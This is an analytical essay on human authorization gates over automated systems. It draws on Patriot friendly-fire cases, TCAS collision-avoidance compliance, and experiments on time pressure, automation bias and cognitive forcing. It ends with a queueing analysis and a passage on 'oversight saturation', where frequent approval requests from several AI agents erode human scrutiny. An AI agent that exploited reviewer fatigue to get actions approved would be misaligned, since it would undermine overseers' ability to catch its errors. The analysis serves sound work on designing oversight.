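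The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew also had a strong reason not to wait, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) leaves open whether the battery that shot down the Tornado was in automatic mode, and according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. The crew may therefore have approved what the screen showed them at a consent gate, rather than failed to veto a machine.

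### How a second look became an order to fire

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. This was meant to work as a consent gate, since Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot.

About ten days after the first shootdown, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a shot, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no missile where the track had been, and its seeker locked on to the F/A-18.

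The gate failed because the tactical director intended the command as a preparatory step, but the equipment executed it as an order to fire. He either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. A person cannot deliberately authorize an action if the control for authorizing it looks like a routine preparatory step.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, concluding that he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The board knew during its review that the track was false, but the tactical director had to find that out while the interceptor was in flight. Even if he could have, the only remaining safeguard was a veto that he had seconds to use.

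### Why the Patriot crews faced so many false threats

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's procedures and software suited heavy missile attacks better than they suited the war in Iraq. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 per missile.

At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces many dangerous mistakes. If $f$ is the chance that Patriot mistakes a friendly sortie for a threat, the share of its alarms that are real is

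$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{9}{9 + 41{,}000\,f}$$

If Patriot made one mistake in every 10,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. The Board noted that up to 60 units could observe the same aircraft repeatedly, which gave Patriot millions of chances to make an error.

American Patriot units fired 11 times, nine times at hostile ballistic missiles and twice at friendly aircraft. The crews may have caught other errors, but their catch rate is unknown because nobody has published how many false tracks they correctly ignored. The only supposed anti-radiation missile that a crew shot down was the Tornado, so there was little recent experience to support training crews to trust the system when it identified a target as an anti-radiation missile.

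The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, considering eight of the nine engagements of ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably so. Hawley also defends automatic firing against a mass attack, because having to approve each shot could overwhelm the crew. He objects to using the same setting in crowded airspace where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles.

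### What changed after the shootdowns

The first change barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless the Air Force, which controlled their operations, specifically allowed it. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that permission, so the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the extra consent gate was never tested against one.

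The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new displays, software and training to support it. The British inquiry recommended measures that take effect before the battery crew has to decide, including testing every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and making sure that a cockpit warning appears whenever the equipment fails. A pilot who knows the equipment has failed can follow a special return procedure, so the crew may never face a false threat.

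The Army also tested a new coordination centre that would take firing decisions away from the two people in each battery's control van. The centre would bring in information from more sources, but Hawley cautioned in 2007 that the Army had yet to show it could do so in time. In an operational test in 2006, friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still too frequent. By 2017 the Army had taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley thought their training was still too short and they moved on before they became proficient.

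### Does a veto window of seconds amount to control?

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who is out of the loop spends part of that minute working out what is happening, and one who has only 10 seconds may have no time left to question the machine.

A short veto window can still be useful if the operator already knows something the machine does not. A crew that has just heard by radio that a friendly aircraft is approaching can press "stop" in two seconds because it deliberated before the window opened. An operator who has to gather that information after the alarm, with a button that works for 10 seconds, appears to have control but has little chance to exercise it. Hawley makes the same point about preparation, calling an automated system with an inadequately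 trained crew a "de facto fully automated system".

One possible remedy is to replace the veto with a consent gate, so that the system no longer fires when the person doesn't respond. Experiments give this idea some support. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) describes an experiment in which 12 people supervised one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. The participants worked with full manual control, with a consent gate and with only a veto. The computer's advice was always right for half of them and right 95 percent of the time for the rest.

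Performance was clearly better with the consent setting than with manual control or the veto setting, but the effects on workload, trust and awareness depended on the number of drones and the accuracy of the advice. The experiment had only 12 participants, so it is better evidence that the default can affect performance than it is of how large the effect would be in combat.

Consent also fails when people cannot see what they are approving. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight simulated descents. In each descent, a clearance from air traffic control either contained conflicting goals or led the aircraft's automation to act inappropriately. The pilots had to approve the automation's plan before it took effect, so they could have stopped it.

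The pilots Olson and Sarter studied often missed the conflict and let the plan go ahead, especially when time was short. They did worst when the clearance was sound but the automation carried it out wrongly, above all when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed these misses to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next. Similarly, in the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director's order did more than he expected.

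### TCAS: complying without deliberating

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) handles an equally urgent problem differently. A unit on each airliner tracks nearby aircraft and calculates how soon one could collide with it. It usually first warns the pilots that another aircraft is close. If the risk continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would pass. When both aircraft carry TCAS, their units coordinate so one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

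The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to respond to an advisory immediately, even if air traffic control has told them to do something else. The only exception is for a manoeuvre that would endanger the aircraft. This is a form of pre-authorization, or approval in advance for a defined set of actions. Regulators and engineers considered the choice for years, so a pilot with seconds to avoid a collision does not have to work out where the other aircraft is going or which way to turn.

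TCAS assumes that pilots will start to respond within 5 seconds of the first advisory, and within about half that time if the advisory changes. A climb advisory normally calls for 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the two aircraft would pass each other 25 seconds after the advisory, a pilot who responds in 5 seconds has 20 seconds to climb and gains about 500 feet of separation, ignoring the time it takes to reach that climb rate. A pilot who takes 15 seconds to respond gains only half as much, and gains none if the advisory comes just 15 seconds before the aircraft would pass.

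In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. A controller had told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an advisory to climb, but the crew continued to descend. The crew of the other aircraft, a Boeing cargo plane, also descended, following their own TCAS advisory. The Tupolev pilots had only seconds to choose between conflicting instructions. International rules became stricter after the collision and now state clearly that a TCAS advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction, which removes that choice.

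Engineers also improved the system. According to an FAA booklet, version 7.1 is better at reversing its instructions when two aircraft move in the same vertical direction, as they did over Überlingen. It also replaced the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which did not specify a direction, with "Level off, level off".

### How well do pilots follow TCAS?

Pilots comply with collision-avoidance advisories (TCAS RAs) much less reliably than the design assumes. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, checked 12 months of radar recordings from the core of European airspace. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) reports that pilots often did not fly the advisories correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), says that 38 percent were flown correctly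 and 34 percent in the opposite direction.

Other accounts of the EUROCONTROL work give different numbers. Airbus puts incorrect responses at more than 40 percent. FlightGlobal reports that correct responses to "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30 percent, and that opposite reactions reached 22 percent. The analysts used two scoring methods and separated advisories by type and duration, which probably accounts for much of the variation. By any of these figures, thousands of hours of training and a clear rule have not made the five-second response dependable.

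Radar shows an aircraft's path but not the pilot's reasons for flying it. A pilot who could see the other aircraft may have had a reason not to follow the advisory exactly, and a response too weak to count as correct may still have kept the two aircraft apart. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that its study could not directly determine whether these responses made flying less safe, but it did find cases in which an incorrect response could have left too little separation.

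Pilots did better in a simulator than in the radar results. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, reported that pilots complied for an average of 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68 percent of runs. A training programme was effective, but changing the traffic display made no significant difference. The gap between the simulator and radar results could have several causes, including different scoring, but it is consistent with the nuclear evidence that people respond more quickly when they expect an emergency.

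Manufacturers can also automate the response. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory or shows pilots how to fly it by hand. Pritchett and Fleming found that an automatic response increased full compliance but did much worse on advisories that required a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Automating the manoeuvre therefore solves one timing problem, but the automation needs testing in unusual cases.

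### What separates TCAS from the failures

TCAS succeeds more because of its design than because of human performance. The table lists the time each crew had and the judgement it had to make.

| Case | Time assumed or available | Time taken or needed | What the crew had to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | 4 seconds | About 12 seconds to the first correction on the Ethiopian flight | Why the nose kept dropping, and which alert mattered |
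| Flight 1549 | About 16 seconds to turn back | 35 seconds in the realistic test | Whether the engines would restart and which runway was in reach |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Under 10 seconds to 1 minute | Not published | Whether the radar symbol was right |
| TCAS | 5 seconds | Often longer, or no correct response | Whether the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft |

The TCAS time limit is among the shortest, so time alone does not explain the difference. TCAS gives one instruction that names the action, while the 737 MAX crews had to infer the action from several warnings. The TCAS rule also specifies in advance what to do when two sources disagree. The Patriot crew had no comparable way to resolve a conflict between the radar symbol and the possibility that the aircraft was friendly.

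The harm a false alarm can cause is just as important. A pilot who follows an unnecessary advisory usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet and then returns to the assigned altitude, whereas a Patriot crew that follows a false alarm may kill the people in a friendly aircraft. Designers can reasonably train people to obey immediately when following a mistaken instruction does little harm, but training a missile crew that way makes every classification error more dangerous.

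EUROCONTROL's radar study also showed regulators and airlines what pilots actually do. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020) describes a data set of about 9 million flight hours. The poor results led to more training and strengthened the case for automatic responses. No one checked Boeing's assumption about the 737 MAX in a comparable way, with all the alerts present, until the aircraft was carrying passengers.

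Pre-authorization alone would not have saved the Tornado. A standing order to fire at anything Patriot classified as an anti-radiation missile would have produced the same shot, and an order never to fire would have left the crew exposed to a real missile. The designers of TCAS could settle the decision in advance because moving two aircraft apart is nearly always safe. A Patriot crew could kill people by firing or by holding fire, so it needed better information before the alarm, or a safe way to wait.

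## Does time pressure make people defer to the machine?

A person who has no time to check a machine's proposal may accept it, as the Patriot crew may have done when their radar showed a Tornado as a missile. If haste reliably has this effect, a short deadline weakens an authorization gate in two ways. Some decisions arrive too late, and those that arrive in time depend more on the machine that the gate exists to check. Researchers have tested this by giving people an automated adviser and varying how long they had to answer. Hurried people relied on the adviser more in some experiments but not in others, and relying on it more sometimes improved their results.

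### Experiments with novices

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to find targets in a simulated drone mission using an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and how long people had to evaluate its recommendations. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved the joint performance of person and machine when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

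Time pressure probably improved performance because people overruled good advice less often. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes earlier work in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and so did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people complied and did at least as well as the aid. The 2013 experiment also varied how hard the targets were to find, and complying under time pressure helped less when they were easy to find.

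In an airport luggage screening experiment, by contrast, people showed no sign of depending more on an aid when hurried. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images, with either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85 percent of the time first indicated whether the bag held a weapon. Accuracy was 90.4 percent with 10 seconds and 83.7 percent with 5. Participants were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3 percent) than without it (88.3 percent).

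Most of the accuracy lost under time pressure came from missed weapons. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and by 4 points on bags without one. Participants viewed each image through a small window that they moved with a mouse, so Rieger and colleagues could measure how much of each bag they inspected. Under time pressure, participants inspected less of the image before clearing harmless bags. A reviewer under time pressure can therefore approve too readily without trusting the machine more than usual, because they cut short their search for a reason to refuse.

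In two related experiments, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each bag, with either no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. Time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid when the advice came before people inspected the bag, but harmed only those without an aid when the advice came afterward. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

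*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments in which members of the public solved logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. Participants under time pressure saw a timer count down from 60 seconds on each puzzle and then turn red, but they could keep working. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people adopted.

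In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without the timer. Among those who saw the AI's answer along with the puzzle, overreliance was 51 percent without the timer and 56 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had already worked with the timer kept hurrying after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment, 316 people worked either entirely with the timer or entirely without it. Overreliance was 41 percent without the timer and 59 percent with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

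In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The workers gave an answer, saw the AI's opinion, which was wrong half the time, and could then change their minds. When a bonus depended on answering correctly within 30 seconds, they took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30 and were less accurate. They also seemed worse at telling good advice from bad, but that effect was not statistically significant.

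Tatasciore and Loft studied the task closest to an authorization gate in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject an automated recommendation about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had only 12 seconds. Showing them more of the reasoning behind a recommendation improved their decisions but did not remove the harm from time pressure, perhaps because reading the reasoning also takes time.

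Passport officers make a similar decision under time pressure, reportedly aiming to process each traveller in 40 to 70 seconds. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, an experiment on automated face recognition, supports the view that people rely on the machine more when hurried.

### Pathologists and a 10-second countdown

Novices may defer because they lack the knowledge to disagree. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 professionals who work with tissue samples, including 25 pathologists. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI program's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran during half of the images in each round.

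The AI reduced the average error in the experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they worked at their own pace, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

One kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the estimate also has to support a yes-or-no decision. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. This happened in 67 of the 560 estimates made with its help. The expert corrected a mistake in 29 of them and gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38, or about 7 percent of the 560. Harmful switches therefore outnumbered helpful ones, although the average estimate had improved.

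Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, as 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. It did pull the experts' estimates closer to the AI's. To measure this, Rosbach and colleagues compared how far the expert moved with how far the final answer still was from the advice:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}$$

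Reliance measures how far an expert moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it entirely). An expert who first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a figure one has already seen.

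The harmful switches also looked worse under pressure, with final estimates off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the reliance in these cases as 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. But each average rests on only 19 estimates, and the errors varied so widely that the difference could be chance.

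The 7 percent figure is a share of all the estimates made with AI help, including those where the AI was right, so it does not mean that the experts caught 93 percent of the AI's errors. Some of the 38 switches may also have had little to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice, weeks apart, sometimes give different answers. The experiment had no group that repeated the images without advice.

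The table compares the experiments with available figures. Swaroop's rows cover people who saw the AI's answer from the start, and the score gives half marks for an inferior medicine.

| Experiment | Participants | Time pressure | Reliance when hurried | Performance when hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 45 novices | 5 seconds instead of 10 | No sign of an increase | Accuracy fell from 90% to 84% |
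| Swaroop and colleagues, first | 159 members of the public | 60-second timer, not enforced | 51% to 56% of flawed advice adopted, could be chance | Score fell from 74% to 72% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second | 316 members of the public | 60-second timer, not enforced | 41% to 59% of flawed advice adopted | Score fell from 77% to 74% |
| Haduong and Smith | 302 online workers | 30-second limit for a bonus | No significant change | Accuracy fell |
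| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | 10-second countdown | Rose from 0.48 to 0.54 | Average error rose from 11.7 to 12.2 points, could be chance |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears once the aid's reliability is compared with the person's own. Suppose an aid is right with probability $r$, a person who checks for themselves is right with probability $q$, and the person accepts the advice unchecked in a share $d$ of cases. Their overall accuracy is

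$$A = d\,r + (1 - d)\,q$$

More deference raises accuracy when $r$ is greater than $q$ and lowers it when $r$ is smaller. The luggage aid that Rieger and colleagues used was right 85 percent of the time, while participants scored 88 percent without it, so participants had good reason not to rely on it. But time pressure lowers $q$. A person who would do better than the aid with ten seconds may do worse than it with five, so some of the added reliance under pressure is reasonable.

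The effect of time pressure also depends on how hard the advice is to check. People judging whether hotel reviews are fake are right only about 55 percent of the time, so another ten seconds would have done little to help Haduong and Smith's participants check the advice. In the 2013 drone experiment, people could find the easy targets by themselves and gained less from complying. Time pressure should change reliance most when people could check the advice with enough time but cannot finish before the deadline.

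A deadline also has to be short for the particular task. In earlier face-matching experiments without AI, people were right about 60 percent of the time when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90 percent of the time with 2 seconds or no limit. Other studies, however, found that 2 seconds was still too short. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the experiments which found more dependence used much harsher deadlines than theirs, which may have forced people to rely on the aid. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance, so a 10-second countdown may have been mild for them.

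How an experiment assigns people to deadlines can also hide an effect. Swaroop and colleagues found a clear increase only when each person worked under a single condition. Rosbach and colleagues had every expert work both with and without the countdown, which was sensible with so few experts available. If some experts carried the hurried pace over to the untimed images, the countdown's true effect on reliance is larger than the measured one.

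Finally, a reviewer can lose time at two stages. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Cutting the time before the first answer did not consistently change how much people relied on the AI. Cutting the time to reconsider afterwards usually made them rely on it less, presumably because keeping their answer was quicker than changing it. A person in a hurry takes whichever course needs the least work, which means accepting the machine's proposal if it is already on the screen.

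### Why overall accuracy misleads

Most of these experiments measure the combined accuracy of a person and an aid. An authorization gate is meant only to stop the machine when it is wrong, and people can catch fewer of the machine's errors even as combined accuracy rises, or the reverse.

If an aid proposes one of two answers and is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who always accepts its proposals is also right 95 percent of the time but catches none of its errors. A second reviewer judges each case without the aid and is right 85 percent of the time. If this reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, the reviewer will catch 85 percent of the aid's errors. The first reviewer's overall accuracy is still ten points higher.

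In 2,000 proposals, 100 would be wrong. The independent reviewer would stop 85 of them but would also refuse 285 of the 1,900 good proposals. Checking is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal (285 divided by 85). In the tank plant, losing the reserve through a split pipe would have to be that much worse than losing a batch of product to a needless shutdown.

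Real reviewers fall between these extremes, accepting some proposals unchecked and examining others. The last two rows of the next table describe invented reviewers whose habits differ roughly as the experiments suggest. The hurried reviewer accepts more proposals unchecked and makes more mistakes when checking.

| Reviewer | Accepts unchecked | Right when checking | Overall accuracy | Catch rate |
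|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 100% | Not applicable | 95% | 0% |
| Always judges independently | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Has enough time | 20% | 85% | 87% | 68% |
| Is hurried | 60% | 75% | 87% | 30% |

The last two reviewers are equally accurate, but the hurried one lets through more than twice as many of the aid's errors. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the shorter deadline did no harm. Swaroop and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. The timer lowered the average score from 77 to 74 percent, while the share of flawed recommendations that people rejected fell from 59 to 41 percent.

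Rice and colleagues found that time pressure improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, and suggested that it might stop people from underusing such aids. That could be good advice for a search task in which all mistakes are about equally serious, but applying it at an authorization gate would raise the accuracy figure by removing the human check.

The example also shows why deferring feels reasonable. The independent reviewer disagrees with the aid 370 times in 2,000, and the aid is right in 285 of those cases, or 77 percent, so someone who wants only to be right as often as possible should defer every time. The catch rate would fall below 85 percent if the reviewer and the aid relied on the same stuck gauge.

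### Is haste the main cause?

Experts also leave machine errors in place when nobody is hurrying them. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. Some teachers got work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the others got work with one, which deserved 2, so the suggested mark was either too harsh or too generous. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had, then asked them all what mark the work should get.

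When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22 percent of the error under the human label. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

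The teachers had the answer in front of them and no deadline, so time pressure cannot explain why they deferred more to the AI. The suggested mark was 3 points too low. Teachers who believed a colleague had given it left nearly half of that error in place, and labelling it as AI-generated increased the remaining error by about a fifth. Much of the problem seems to be anchoring on any mark that someone else has supplied.

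Goulas and colleagues think that teachers read harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73 percent of the label's effect on harsh marks. That evidence is weak, because teachers rated the grader after choosing their own mark and may have been justifying that choice. It also does not fit well with another of their results, that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader whether the mark was harsh or generous.

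The label clearly affected teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but had little or no effect on the rest. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. Still, employers have no reason to assume that staff who are comfortable with AI will be best at catching its errors.

Radiologists can defer far more than the teachers did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures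 were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. These differences show the effect of wrong suggestions but don't measure the effect of time pressure.

The gap appears in other medical work too. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 study, reports that clinicians diagnosing autism were right 62.5 percent of the time when their AI aid was right and 40 percent of the time when it was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis of clinical decision aids, which found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists time pressure, automation bias and anchoring among the reasons clinicians may accept wrong suggestions, but does not separate their effects.

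Some professionals defer too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence when the two overlapped. People can therefore ignore good advice and follow bad advice in the same job, so a designer who only urges them to trust the machine less may lead them to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

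Some of the deference may come from people choosing to make less effort. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. More time would not lead such reviewers to an independent judgement unless something also made them use it. Haste probably still increases deference when a check is possible but slow, as in the alien puzzles.

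### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can require the reviewer to decide before the machine's proposal appears. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a design feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such features in 2021: making people answer first, making them ask for the AI's advice, and making them wait for it. The features reduced overreliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

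Swaroop and colleagues tested whether having people answer before they see an AI's recommendation reduces deference under time pressure. Among people working with the timer, those who saw the AI's answer from the start adopted 59 percent of its flawed recommendations, compared with 44 percent among those who answered first. Answering first took an average of 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. The two groups' overall scores were about the same, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference in how often they adopted flawed recommendations.

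Answering first adds more time for each bad decision it prevents when the AI is wrong less often. The AI's recommendation was flawed in about 40 of every 100 puzzles. Over 100 puzzles, answering first prevented about six bad decisions and added 1,400 seconds, or nearly four minutes for each bad decision prevented. If the AI were flawed only 5 percent of the time and people behaved in the same way, preventing each bad decision would take about half an hour.

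Deciding before seeing the advice also makes more decisions late. Suppose a gate has a 90-second limit, and the median time is 41 seconds when reviewers see the advice first and 55 seconds when they decide first. With the logarithmic spread of 0.6 used earlier, about 10 percent of decisions would miss the limit in the first case and about 21 percent in the second. Whether deciding first is still worthwhile depends on the timeout default, since a late decision does little harm only if the system then moves to a safe state.

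People who answer before seeing the AI's advice can still change a right answer to a wrong one. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, showed participants the AI's opinion only after they had given their own. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Swaroop and colleagues also note a concern from earlier research that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay too little attention to good advice.

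Slowing down only the reviewers and cases that need it could limit the delay. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied on the machine in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. Among these people, answering before seeing the machine's answer raised accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55 to 70 percent. People who seldom overrelied gained little accuracy from it and worked more slowly. The researchers made this comparison after collecting the data, so it needs testing on new data, and a real gate would also need a way to identify hard cases in advance.

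### Delays and warnings

A forced delay gives the reviewer time without requiring an answer first. Swaroop and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and others, which found that giving people more time for a task reduced the influence of the AI's advice. The delay has to fit within the time available, and it applies to every case, including the many in which the machine is right. It helps only if the reviewer uses it to examine something other than the machine's proposal.

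A warning takes only a few seconds to read. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify invented tissue samples by the colour of most of their cells. An AI labelled each sample, and it was always wrong about one type, which made up 10 of the 60 samples. Students who had read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 percent of these samples. Those who had read that 80 percent were correct misclassified 20 percent, and those who had read nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29 percent.

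The two messages gave the same information, so the wording may matter, but the difference between their effects was small enough to be chance. Only the difference between the "20 percent wrong" message and no message was statistically reliable. The warning did not make students reject correct advice more often. It also did more than correct a mistaken belief about the AI. Students who had read no message guessed afterwards that the AI was wrong 22 percent of the time, slightly more than the true 17 percent, but they had followed its errors most often. Skitka's students had also underestimated their aid and followed it anyway.

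In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on the misleading samples from about 30 to 17 percent. In their third, people who had read the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI. A warning can therefore reduce people's deference to a machine's answer without eliminating it.

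Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only a few studies of whether knowing more about AI improves clinicians' decisions, and in those studies the knowledge had either no effect or a harmful one. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "It’s not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." She argues that people also need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, and her team is developing a course for teachers based on this idea.

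Laws that require organisations to make overseers aware of automation bias use much the same remedy as Vicente and Matute's warning. But the participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments had no deadline and could do the task almost perfectly without help. A reviewer who has read the warning but is short of time may distrust the machine's proposal and still be unable to check it. The second and third experiments lasted only about 14 minutes, too short to show whether people still heed a warning after months of approvals.

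## What happens when approvals come too often?

An authorization gate can fail even without a deadline if requests arrive faster than reviewers can properly consider them. A reviewer who needs 90 seconds per request can handle at most 40 an hour, even without pausing.

Delays build up well before that limit, because requests arrive unevenly and one that comes during a review has to wait. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer who takes requests in order, with random arrivals and random review lengths. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle $\mu$, the average time from a request to its decision is

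$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The table uses $\mu = 40$. The last column shows the share of decisions that take more than 20 minutes, the time available in the first tank example.

| Requests per hour | Share of the hour spent reviewing | Average wait plus review | Decisions that take over 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | 0.1% |
| 30 | 75% | 6 minutes | 4% |
| 36 | 90% | 15 minutes | 26% |
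| 39 | 98% | 60 minutes | 72% |
| 60 | Over 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Increasing requests from 30 to 36 an hour makes the average delay two and a half times as long, even though the reviewer gives each request the same attention. Real queues differ somewhat from the model. If review times had the logarithmic spread of 0.6 used earlier, the average delays would be about 5 minutes at 30 requests an hour and 11 minutes at 36. Delays would be longer if requests arrived in bursts, as alarms do when one fault affects several sensors.

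At 60 requests an hour, a reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each falls behind by 20 every hour and ends an eight-hour shift with 160 unanswered requests, or four hours' work. To keep up, the reviewer would have to cut the average review to less than a minute. Managers will notice a backlog, but they may see faster reviews as efficiency.

A single AI agent that stops at every consent gate cannot create a backlog, because it waits for an answer before proposing anything else. But its user is waiting too, so every careful review delays the user's own work. Several agents working at once do create a queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the resulting "oversight saturation," in which repeated requests erode the reviewer's scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex, possibly long before any failure reveals the problem.

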